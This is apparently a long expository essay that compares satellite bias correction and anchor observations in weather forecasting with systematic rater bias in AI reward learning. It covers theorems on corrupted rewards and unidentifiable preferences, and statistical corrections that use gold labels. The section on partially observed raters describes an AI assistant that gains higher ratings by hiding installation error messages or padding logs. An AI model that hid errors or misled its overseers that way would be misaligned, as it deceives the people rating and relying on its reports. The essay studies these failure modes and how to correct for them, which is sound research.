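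Increasing every measured bending angle by 0.1% turned the harm into a small benefit. The team then got a better result by leaving the measurements alone and changing two constants in the formula that relates bending to temperature, pressure and humidity, one by 0.05% and the other by 3.5%. Forecast error was then 0.50% lower than in the control run when measured against radiosondes, and 0.25% lower when measured against ECMWF. With further changes and 20,000 profiles a day, the reductions reached 0.70% and 1.05%.

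Bowler and Lewis say they have no theoretical justification for the particular changes, which they chose to bring the average difference between the measurements and the forecast close to zero. In effect, they corrected an anchor towards the model, which is what anchors are meant to prevent, and they acknowledge that this difference cannot be used to separate a bias in the measurements from one in the forecast. There are arguments for the changes. The formula dates from 1953, and one estimate puts its error at about 0.1%. The improvement also appeared in comparisons with radiosondes, though ROM SAF (2016), a European centre for occultation data, reports that radiosondes and occultation have opposing biases. It remains unclear why the Met Office's results differed from those of ECMWF and the German weather service, where adding the same data reduced the random part of the forecast error without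 any adjustment.

Eyre's formula for biased anchors predicts that as w₁ grows, the background moves away from the model's bias and towards the anchors' own. An anchor bias too small to notice at 2,000 profiles a day can therefore matter at 20,000.

### What centres do where anchors are lacking

VarBC can drift above the altitudes that good anchors reach. Bormann and colleagues show that corrections to upper-stratospheric channels drifted unrealistically as they absorbed the model's bias. ECMWF stopped the drift by leaving AMSU-A channel 14 uncorrected, but this also left in place the real differences between copies of the instrument on different satellites.

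Constrained VarBC, which Han and Bormann developed at ECMWF, corrects the channel but adds a term to the cost function that penalises large corrections. Ordinary VarBC penalises changes since the previous cycle, which slows a drift but does not limit its total size, because each cycle starts from the previous cycle's value.

In the two-degree example, suppose the forecast returns to 10 degrees in every cycle and the satellite always reads 12, with no random error. The forecast and the previous bias estimate both have a variance of 1. Ordinary VarBC estimates the satellite's bias as 1 in the first cycle, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2, which would adjust the satellite completely to the forecast. With an added penalty of β², which stays centred on zero from one cycle to the next, the estimate settles at 1 and the analysis at 11 degrees.

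The constraint rests on a judgement that the instrument's bias is probably small. It adds no evidence about the air, so it is only as reliable as that judgement. If the satellite reads 2 degrees warm, the constrained system will leave the analysis 1 degree too warm indefinitely. For upper-stratospheric channels, there were good grounds for the judgement because the model was known to be less accurate than the instrument. By 2023 ECMWF was using the constraint operationally for AMSU-A channel 14 and for channel 15 of ATMS, a newer microwave instrument.

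Centres can also choose which data they use to estimate the coefficients. Eyre advises care with radiances affected by cloud or land, and advises against predictors such as land-surface temperature, whose forecast errors may be large and change quickly. Fowler and colleagues add that centres could create more anchors by correcting other observations, such as aircraft temperatures, before assimilation. ECMWF currently corrects aircraft data within VarBC, so in Eyre's terms they count towards w₂ and do not act as anchors.

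A more ambitious approach is to estimate the model's bias too. Standard 4D-Var assumes that the model is perfect within the window. Weak-constraint 4D-Var adds a correction to the model's equations and solves for it along with the state. Slides from ECMWF report that this cut a temperature bias in the stratosphere by up to half, from −0.6 to −0.3 degrees Celsius. In Eyre's model, halving the model bias b_m halves the bias in the background and the analysis, even if the anchors stay the same.

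Correcting the model's bias as well as the satellite's also makes it harder to tell the two apart. If the forecast is 10 degrees and the satellite reads 12, any pair of biases that differ by 2 degrees will fit. Francis and colleagues attribute ECMWF's recent success to two conditions in the stratosphere. The model's bias there extends over large areas while errors in the starting state are smaller in scale, so the system can distinguish them, and there is plenty of occultation data. Fowler and colleagues report that few other centres have made the method work, and they expect that those that do will still need anchors. Francis's doctoral thesis, *Bias correction of satellite data in data assimilation for numerical weather prediction* (2023), examined systems that correct one or both kinds of bias and found that the location, timing and precision of the anchors still mattered.

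## The case that human feedback has no anchor

A forecasting centre that doubts a satellite can check it against a balloon, which measures the same air by other means. Some researchers argue that AI developers have nothing comparable. Developers are trying to measure what people want, or would want if they understood the consequences, and every known way of finding that out relies on human judgement. A developer who doubts the raters can ask an expert, write down principles or watch what users do, but these sources may contain the same systematic errors. If they do, collecting more data from them makes the average more precise without removing the shared error.

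Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". A model trained to predict ratings does best when it predicts such errors too. In the earlier example of raters who reward a confident tone, a better reward model gives a better estimate of r + b, the deserved score plus the undeserved credit, but not of r alone.

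Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts. A system with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and training on those failures corrects the belief. But a wrong goal can lead to the same behavior as the right one in every case the developers test, so a system that has it may never fail in training.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that a developer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including their answer to every possible question. The developer therefore has no more data of this kind to collect. Christiano argues that even then nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

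An AI system meant to make better decisions than people has to separate the mistakes in human behaviour from the parts worth keeping. That distinction comes from a model of human error, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Developers can't choose the error model by how well it predicts behaviour, because a perfect prediction includes the mistakes and would only lead to a perfect imitation.

Christiano concedes that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, though probably not for designing a city. He presents the general case as an open problem that cognitive science might solve. Several formal results are meant to show the stronger claim that data of this kind cannot determine the right error model at all.

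### Two worlds with the same observations

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent observes only C_s(R(s)), where the corruption function C_s can turn any true value into any other and can differ from state to state. They measure failure by regret, the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the agent's policy collected.

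For Theorem 11, they take any pair of reward and corruption functions and construct a reversed pair:

```
R⁻(s)   = 1 − R(s)
C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)
```

In the reversed world the agent observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which is C_s(R(s)) again. The observations are identical, so the agent behaves identically in both worlds however long it explores. But a policy that collects a total of G over t steps in the original world collects t − G in the reversed one. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The largest in the reversed world is then t − m, which gives:

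```
regret in the original world  =  M − G
regret in the reversed world  =  (t − m) − (t − G)  =  G − m
sum of the two                =  M − m
```

Since the two regrets add up to M − m, one of them must be at least half of it. M − m is also the most regret that any policy could have in that world. This holds in the world where M − m is largest, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible regret.

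Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gets a perfect reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited its sensor. Suppose the reading is 1 in the shower and 0 while the robot bakes cakes. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the shower misses no reward if the readings are right and 100 units if they are reversed. Baking carries the opposite risk. Splitting the time equally misses 50 units in either case, and no strategy has a better worst case.

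Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. A satellite whose error could be any function of the true radiance would be just as useless. Forecasting centres avoid this problem by assuming that a few predictors describe the bias. Theorem 11 shows that reward learning also needs some restriction on the bias, but leaves open whether a reasonable restriction would be enough.

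Theorem 16 covers one such restriction, that corruption is rare, with at most two corrupt states. The environment is also easy, because the agent can reach and stay in any state, and many states have high reward. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the true reward from the readings, and maximises the true reward it expects.

An agent might face ten states with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. After visiting them all, it settles in the one it expects to be best, say the one that reads 1.0. The same readings could have come from a world in which that state is worth 0.1, the state that reads 0.1 is worth 1.0, and the other eight readings are correct. In that world the agent earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0, a regret of 0.9. With n states the regret is 1 − 1/n, so with 100 states it is 0.99. A different prior might lead the agent to prefer another state,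 but the readings could also have come from a world in which that state is the worst. The argument fails only for the rare priors that leave the agent with no single favourite state.

This is still a worst case. If the two states with swapped readings were chosen at random, the state that reads 1.0 would be one of them a fifth of the time with ten states and a fiftieth of the time with 100. Adding states therefore improves the typical outcome, although it makes the worst case worse.

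Defenders of the no-anchor view can reply that rater errors don't affect training at random. Training searches for high scores, so it favors outputs that raters mistakenly score too high. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim, describes this as adverse selection for outputs that look good to the rater but are bad. On this view, Theorem 16 describes the direction in which training pushes, though not how far it gets.

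Everitt and colleagues also show that knowing that some states are free of corruption can remove the problem. They derive that result for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, and suggest that irrational humans require different assumptions. A rater's error depends on what the rater is judging, so moving the agent to another state doesn't remove it.

### Preferences and irrationality

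*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) starts, as Christiano does, from complete knowledge of a person's behaviour. It splits the person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observed behaviour is π = p(R), and the task is to recover R.

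Their Theorem 1 shows that behaviour alone puts no constraint on the reward function R. For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour when given that R. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person did.

Consider a man who says he wants to quit smoking and then lights a cigarette. Most people would say that he wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation. Three extreme explanations fit his behaviour equally well, and would fit anybody's:

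| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing: every outcome has reward 0 | Does the same thing whatever the reward |
| Exactly what they do at every moment | Always picks the action with the highest reward |
| The opposite of what they do at every moment | Always picks the action with the lowest reward |

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair (p, R) needs only a few more instructions, to apply p to R, to produce the behaviour. It therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But each pair in the table can be produced from the behaviour with a few instructions, such as "assign reward 1 to whatever the person does,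 and 0 to everything else", so all three are about as simple as any fitting explanation can be.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its negative. For any planner p, there is a planner −p defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), the original behaviour, and adds only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. If "wants health, gives in to temptation" fits the smoker, so does "wants illness, and mostly fails to bring it about".

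These proofs make the mild assumption that the programming language's basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the extreme ones, so that a preference for simplicity would rule it out. Their main argument is that a sensible explanation must include detailed quantities. In experiments on anchoring bias, for instance, when people had just thought about the last digits of their social security number, those digits affected what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences would have to include the size of every such effect.

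A weak restriction on the planner is enough to rule out the negatives. If we assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, we can reject both "wants illness" and the bottom row of the table. The middle row is harder to dismiss. An AI system that accepted it would do what people already do, which is the imitation Christiano describes. To do better, it would have to know that the cigarette was a mistake and the morning run was not, and it couldn't learn this from the assumption that people are roughly rational. Rater bias is the same kind of problem, because raters are mostly right and nothing in their choices marks the wrong ones.

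Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption that separates wants from mistakes "normative", because observation alone cannot establish it. But people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these would let a system infer the rest from data.

### A biased user who behaves like an unbiased one

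A planner with no constraints is hardly a realistic model of a person. But *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a bias described by only two numbers.

Their user chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability m that the user doesn't know. The user learns by a standard method called Thompson sampling: keep a range of plausible values for each option, draw one value at random from each range, choose the option with the highest draw, and update its range after the result. The bias affects how the user perceives results. The user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. The user then reasons correctly from these distorted perceptions, in which each option has an effective mean:

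```
effective mean = u·m + v·(1 − m)
```

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, an option that really succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 51% of the time. The table applies the formula to four options, first with these values and then with a more severe bias.

| Option | True mean | Effective mean, u = 0.75 and v = 0.15 | Effective mean, u = 0.30 and v = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
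| A | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.625 |

Theorem 4.3 compares this user with an unbiased one whose options actually succeed at the effective rates. The two start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of making each first choice. Whichever option they choose, they are equally likely to record a success. After any given record they hold the same beliefs, so they also have the same chance of making each next choice. This holds in every round, so any given sequence of choices is equally likely to come from either user, however long it is. An observer who starts out thinking it 50% likely that the user is biased will still think so after a million choices. When Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish between simulated users, using up to 800 choices from each, the accuracy was 50%, as the theorem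 implies.

Even a bias that nobody can detect may not matter. With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, the gaps between the options shrink, but the user still favours C, the best option. With u = 0.30 and v = 0.80, the order reverses, and the user will come to favour A, the worst of the four. But this reversal requires a user who is more likely to see a failure as a success than to see a success as one, which would be unusual.

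A more ordinary bias can do similar damage if it affects some options more than others. Suppose the user sees B and C accurately but mistakes half of D's failures for successes, perhaps because D presents its results confidently. D's effective mean is then 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.675, which is higher than C's 0.60. The proof also holds when u and v differ between options, so an observer could not detect this bias from the choices either.

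The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that the observer sees only the user's choices and doesn't know how often the options really succeed. In the simulations, an observer who could also see the real payoffs learned which users were biased. The result therefore holds even when the form of the bias is very tightly restricted, but not when the observer can check the outcomes independently. The second assumption is that the bias stays the same whatever the user believes. Confirmation bias doesn't meet this assumption, because it discounts failures more heavily the surer the user already is. Whether choices alone can expose it is an open question, but Biechy and colleagues prove that deliberate interventions can. They also show that confirmation bias can keep a user on an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, users with this bias had lost 17 times as much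 as unbiased users after 1,000 choices.

Developers more often train on comparisons than on sequences of choices, and these have the same ambiguity. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a rater who may not attend fully to the difference between two outputs and may have a default leaning towards one of them. The logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A to B is then:

```
log-odds = attention × (r(A) − r(B)) + default
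```

Suppose raters prefer A 73% of the time, which makes the log-odds about 1. A reward difference of 1 explains this with full attention and no default, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of 0 with a default of 1 also explains it, as does a difference of −1 with full attention and a default of 2, in which case B is the better answer. More comparisons can only confirm the 73%. With a larger reward model, all three explanations would still fit the data equally well, and with a prior over rewards, the choice between them would depend only on the prior.

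If raters have no defaults and attention is never negative, the preferred output must have the higher reward, so comparisons recover the order of the outputs, though not the size of the differences between them. But the assumption of no defaults is strong, because it rules out any leaning towards a confident tone or a longer answer.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters also make systematic errors when they reason well but lack information. This matters more as AI systems work through long tasks and people see only a summary or a log. Earlier work showed that if raters see everything and make only the random errors of the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine the value of each complete course of action, up to a constant that makes no difference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps that model of choice and changes only what raters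 see. Its raters form beliefs about what happened from partial observations, then compare the values they expect.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. A log with no message could mean that the assistant never attempted the installation, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If raters think the second explanation is unlikely enough, the assistant gets the best ratings by hiding errors. In another example, the log shows no message after a successful installation, and suspicious raters assume the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then gets the best ratings by producing long logs that the raters would rather not read.

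Lang and colleagues prove that when such training produces behaviour that is not truly the best, that behaviour leads raters to overestimate it more than they would the best behaviour, sacrifices real performance to stop them from underestimating it, or does both. The proof covers cases in which the same events always produce the same observations.

A developer who knows what raters believe might be able to allow for it. Lang and colleagues grant this knowledge in full, along with unlimited comparisons, and find that some ambiguity can remain. Return to the software, and suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Raters who see this log think it 90% likely that the messages were on. Let a be the value of success with the messages on and b its value with them off. The ratings reveal only the average:

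```
0.9a + 0.1b = 5
```

This fits a = 5 and b = 5. It also fits a = 6 and b = −4, which would make switching the messages off bad, and a = 4 and b = 14, which would make it the best thing the assistant can do. The equation has the same form as x + β = 12 in the satellite example, and more ratings of the same log only give the same equation again.

This result is harder than the others to dismiss as a product of extreme assumptions, because its raters have no prejudices and the developer knows exactly how they think. But the ambiguity doesn't always arise. Lang and colleagues show that in the example of the long logs the ratings do determine the values, because the value of a course of action is the sum of the values of its steps and the same steps recur in different combinations. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about raters' beliefs causes only a small mistake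 in the inferred values. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that allowed for raters' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

Better information would also fix the problem, though it would not fix a prejudice. If raters saw the assistant's commands as well as its log, a and b would appear in separate equations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work by analysing how much ambiguity remains under different models of raters' beliefs, and it proposes a way to use such models in practice.

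### How rater bias enters a reward model

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace a bias from the raters to the behaviour of the trained system. They suggest that stressful working conditions, such as long exposure to disturbing material, may change what raters reward, perhaps making them favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

Suppose two answers are equally good, so that raters under normal conditions prefer each one half the time. If a fifth of the judgements come from raters under strain, and strain raises their preference for the validating answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this exactly gives the validating answer an unearned lead of:

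```
Δr = ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.12
```

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, and they write that the size of the effect in real systems is still unmeasured. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little from the ranking of AI answers. There is better evidence for other rater biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views.

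More data would make the estimate of raters' preferences more precise, but it would not reveal the bias. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the preference rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a developer could barely tell 0.53 from 0.50. With 100,000, it is about 0.16 points, and the developer would know that raters prefer the validating answer but still wouldn't know that the rate ought to be 0.50. Shared working conditions make the estimate less precise without changing the bias. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

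Training can then enlarge the effect. Developers usually train a system to score highly on the reward model while penalising it for moving away from its starting behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(Δr/λ). With λ = 1, a lead of 0.12 raises those odds by 13%. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3.3, so if two answers were equally likely before training, the favoured one becomes 77% likely, even though only 53% of raters preferred it.

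This argument needs only a small, consistent error, so it holds under almost any restriction on the kind of bias. But the harm is also limited, since a system that offers too much sympathy is hardly lethal. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* raises this objection to Yudkowsky, asking why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The other agrees that an error that was slight everywhere would be harmless, but argues that in many situations ratings are very far from what people want. The first accepts that such large errors would be a serious problem, and adds that nobody can predict what situations powerful systems will bring about. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example is not evidence of errors that large.

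*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) addresses the case between these two, in which feedback is biased only in a fixed subset of situations. With a limited number of queries, a learner cannot reliably distinguish the true objective from one that differs within that subset, unless it has another source of information that meets certain conditions. Training can also make those situations more common, because the flawed score is easiest to raise there.

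### Where the restrictions come from

Each of these ambiguities can be resolved by some assumption about raters, for example that they have no defaults or that their errors are rare and occur in known places. In its strongest form, the no-anchor view is that it is unclear how anyone could know the assumption is true, because people would have to judge which human judgements are mistaken, and those judgements may be biased too. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that such judgements vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Participants in studies of a well-known puzzle about choice under risk disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions also affects what people report about their own values.

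Taken this far, the argument would also rule out anchors in weather forecasting, because no forecasting centre can be certain that a reference is unbiased. Centres still use imperfect anchors when the alternative is worse.

The no-anchor view therefore requires both that every judgement depends on people and that the more careful judgements share the errors of the ordinary ones. Radiosondes and radio occultation are useful checks on each other because their errors have unrelated causes, such as sunlight warming a balloon's sensor and inaccurate constants in the formula for how radio signals bend. An error in one will therefore usually appear as a disagreement with the other. An expert with a week to examine an answer and a rater with two minutes may both favour a confident tone, and comparing their judgements would then not reveal the bias. If only the rater favours it, the comparison would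 expose the bias. None of the theorems settles which is the case, because they treat human feedback as a single source.

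## The case that some feedback can serve as an anchor

Proponents of anchors argue that some sources of human feedback contain only small errors, or errors with different causes from those in ordinary ratings. A developer who knows which source to trust can leave it uncorrected and use it to estimate the bias of the rest, as forecasting centres do with balloon measurements. Researchers have proposed several candidates, which differ in what a developer must assume about them and in how much of an AI system's work they cover.

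### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so the household robot whose wet sensor gives a perfect reading in the shower can't check that reading from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. For example, a robot in the kitchen, where its sensor works, could ask a person how useful it is for a robot to stand in the shower.

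They assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report is about. Designers may know that some states are safe, meaning that every report received there is correct. At most q of the other states are corrupt, and a report received in a corrupt state may be wrong about any state.

Under Theorem 19, the agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can travel between all the states and if each state s′ meets at least one of these conditions:

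```
the agent can observe s′ from a safe state
the agent can observe s′ from more than 2q states
```

In the proof, a report from a safe state is correct by assumption. If there is no such report, the agent takes a majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent can observe s′ from five states, at least three of the five reports are correct. Those three all give the same value, so the majority vote returns the correct value.

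Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with two states. Each state is worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reported rewards of state 1 and state 2, and a question mark means no report.

| Kind of feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

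With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the answer is (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt, which the assumption rules out. With ordinary feedback, the agent can exclude only (1, 0).

Two observers are enough here only because they agree. If the reports in state 2 had been (1, 1), the agent would know that one of the states was corrupt but not which. The theorem requires more than 2q observers, in this case three, so that the agent can settle any disagreement. A single safe state would also let it do so.

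When the conditions hold, the average regret of the Bayesian agent from Theorem 16 falls to zero over time. But the learning phase may be very long. If there are ten states, ten actions and an expected journey of up to three steps between states, the proof guarantees only that an agent exploring at random will finish this phase within about 12 billion steps on average.

Everitt and colleagues then ask which kinds of feedback could meet the conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't, unless there is no corruption. An agent that infers rewards from a supervisor's actions learns mainly about states it could reach within a few steps, so it may have too few observers for each state. Stories about human life can describe any state and reach the agent almost anywhere, which makes a majority vote realistic. People can do careful evaluations back in the laboratory, where designers can make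 sure the equipment works, which gives the agent a safe state.

Safe states fully qualify as anchors because designers decide in advance to trust them. The majority vote requires only a limit on how many sources are wrong. But both conditions concern the channel between the person and the agent. Rater bias doesn't depend on where the agent is, so every observer would pass on the same error and the vote would confirm it. Everitt and colleagues accept that stories and evaluations may contain such biases.

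To use the theorem against rater bias, a developer would have to define the "states" as the conditions under which people judge, such as how much time and expertise they have. A safe state would then be a set of conditions under which people judge correctly.

### Gold labels on a small sample

Developers can measure the random error of feedback without a reference, by asking for the same judgement several times and seeing how much the answers vary. Repeating the question does not reveal bias, which Metz and colleagues point out is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward. They suggest preparing a reference set of cases with known labels, estimating bias by comparing raters' feedback with those labels, and applying the estimate to new feedback.

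Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the statistics of such a comparison. They had scientists in mind who have plenty of machine-learning predictions and only a few proper measurements, but the method works for any cheap score. Suppose a developer has cheap scores for a large set of N items, and both cheap scores and gold labels for a small set of n items. A gold label is a judgement obtained with enough care or expertise to be treated as correct. The estimate of the true average is:

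```
estimate = mean cheap score over the N items
         + mean of (gold − cheap) over the n items
```

The second line is an estimate of the bias with its sign reversed. If the cheap scores tend to be too high, that line is negative and lowers the average.

For example, suppose ordinary raters approve 80% of 10,000 answers. The raters and a group of experts then both judge another 400 answers drawn at random from the same pool. The raters approve 328 (82%) and the experts approve 280 (70%). The experts' approval rate is 12 points lower, so the estimate for the whole pool is 80 − 12 = 68%.

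The uncertainty of this figure has two parts:

```
95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √( var(cheap − gold)/n + var(cheap)/N )
```

Suppose the raters approved 56 answers that the experts rejected, and rejected 8 that the experts approved. The interval is then 68% ± 3.8 points. The expert labels alone would give 70% ± 4.5, and it would take about 550 of them to reach ± 3.8, so the 10,000 ratings add as much precision as roughly 150 more expert labels. If the raters' only mistake had been wrongly approving 5% of answers, the ratings would have added as much as more than 1,100 labels. A developer who treated the ratings as correct would report 80% ± 0.8, a narrow interval centred 12 points too high.

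The method's main attraction is that the estimate stays unbiased however bad the cheap scores are, though bad scores make it less precise. In the basic version, raters who approved answers by tossing a coin would widen the interval to ± 6.7 points, wider than it would be with no ratings at all. A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by giving uninformative scores less weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of gold labels a study needs, and warns that researchers who plan as if predictions were gold labels will collect too few.

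Besides correct gold labels, the method needs both sets of items to come from the same population. If raters are 2 points too generous about short answers and 22 points too generous about long ones, and the pool contains equal numbers of each, the correction should be 12 points. If the experts checked only short answers because they take less time, the correction would be 2 points. Francis and colleagues found the same problem with anchors placed where the forecast had no bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to populations that differ in certain ways.

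*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) emphasises that the cheap scores must also be independent of the gold sample. If a developer fits a reward model to the 400 expert labels and then measures its errors on the same 400 answers, the errors will look too small.

The method suits evaluation best, because the developer wants an average. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to rankings that a language model has judged. Training is harder because it depends on which answers the raters overrate, and a correction to the average measures only how generous they are overall.

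Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, get around this by correcting the training objective itself. They consider a developer with many comparisons labelled by a language model and a few labelled by people. Their starting point is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO minimises a loss, a number that is large when the system favours the answer that the label rejects. The corrected loss is:

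```
corrected loss = mean loss on the AI-labelled pairs
               − mean of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)
                 on the human-labelled pairs
```

This is the estimator above with a loss in place of a score. Any change to the system affects both lines, so the correction can differ between long and short answers, or between confident and tentative ones, as long as the human-labelled pairs include enough of each. If the answers in the human-labelled set came from a different system, the method gives more weight to pairs that the current system would be likely to produce.

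According to their error bound, the number of human labels needed is proportional to how often human and AI labels disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, training on a tenth as many human labels plus enough AI labels gives about the same guarantee as training on human labels alone.

They tested the method by training a small model to write positive film reviews. They started with labels they treated as correct, reversed 40% of them at random, and then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. The table shows how often a sentiment classifier scored the trained model's review above the starting model's.

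| Training labels | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Mixture of damaged and correct labels, no correction | 83.9% |
| Same labels, corrected loss | 93.3% |
| All labels correct | 96.1% |

The correction recovered most of the loss, but the experiment was an easy test of whether it can handle bias. Reversing 40% of the labels at random weakens a preference without changing its direction. If 90% of people prefer answer A, 58% of the labels still favour it after the reversals. A judge that favours long answers would reverse the direction of some preferences. The formula should correct for that too, but this experiment doesn't show that it does. Also, the "correct" labels for the film reviews came from a language model, though the summarisation test of the same method used human labels.

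*DeDPO* (2026) reports similar success with image generators. Its corrected training on synthetic labels matched or beat training on human labels throughout.

In both studies, human judgement is the anchor and an AI judge is the instrument that needs correcting. The method brings the AI's labels into line with the raters' but doesn't correct the raters' own bias. To correct that, a developer would need gold labels that are better than ordinary ratings.

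### A click with a known meaning

Gold labels require someone to examine cases one by one. Recommendation systems handle too many cases for that, and only the user knows whether a post was worth reading. But users sometimes give a signal that is hard to misread. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used one such signal at Twitter to interpret all the others.

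Milli and colleagues studied a system that sent users notifications about posts they might like. Users could open a notification, reply to the post, share it, follow a link, or linger over it. They could also click "See less often". Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody clicks that button on something they value, and used it as their "anchor variable".

A simplified calculation shows how one button can calibrate everything else. Suppose that 10% of users who don't value a notification click "See less often", and that nobody else does. For any other behaviour, such as following a link:

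```
share who clicked the button = share who did not value it × 0.10
```

If 2% of the people who followed the link clicked the button, then 0.02/0.10 = 20% of them did not value the notification, and 80% did. If 0.5% of the people who replied clicked it, then 95% of them valued the notification. The estimate works even if most dissatisfied users ignore the button, as long as the developer knows what fraction of them click it, which here is 10%.

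The general result also holds when some satisfied users click the button. For each pattern of other behaviour, the records show how many users clicked and how many didn't. These counts give two equations in two unknowns, the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied users with that pattern. The equations have a unique solution if the two groups click at different, known rates. This is like adding a second equation to x + β = 12 in the earlier satellite example.

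Milli and colleagues make three assumptions about the button. The first is that dissatisfied and satisfied users click it at different rates, whatever else they have done. The second is that a click doesn't influence any of the other recorded behaviours, which is plausible because it is usually the last thing a user does with a notification. The third is that once a user has clicked, the behaviours that made the click more likely give no further information about whether the user valued the notification, so a click is equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened it.

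These assumptions aren't enough to determine the click rates. To calculate them, Milli and colleagues also took the frequencies of all the behaviours from three days of data on millions of users, set the meaning of a click by assumption, and set the overall share of notifications that users value at one half. They argue that this last choice matters little because it only rescales the results.

The records don't contain the last input, which is how often users open valued and unvalued notifications. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If users opened 4% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, they must open 4% of unvalued notifications and 16% of valued ones, since the average of 4 and 16 is 10. If 0.2%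 of all notifications were both opened and marked "See less often", the click rate for opened but unvalued notifications would be 0.2% / (0.5 × 4%) = 10%, the figure used above.

Milli and colleagues call this step heuristic and say it needs care. An algorithm that has learned to attract clicks will raise the opening rate for reasons other than value, and the calculation will count the difference as value.

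The results also depended on the assumed relationships between behaviours. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour, under three versions of the model. A value above 0.5 means the behaviour is evidence of value.

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent, given value | Opening does not affect use of the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
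| Clicked on the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
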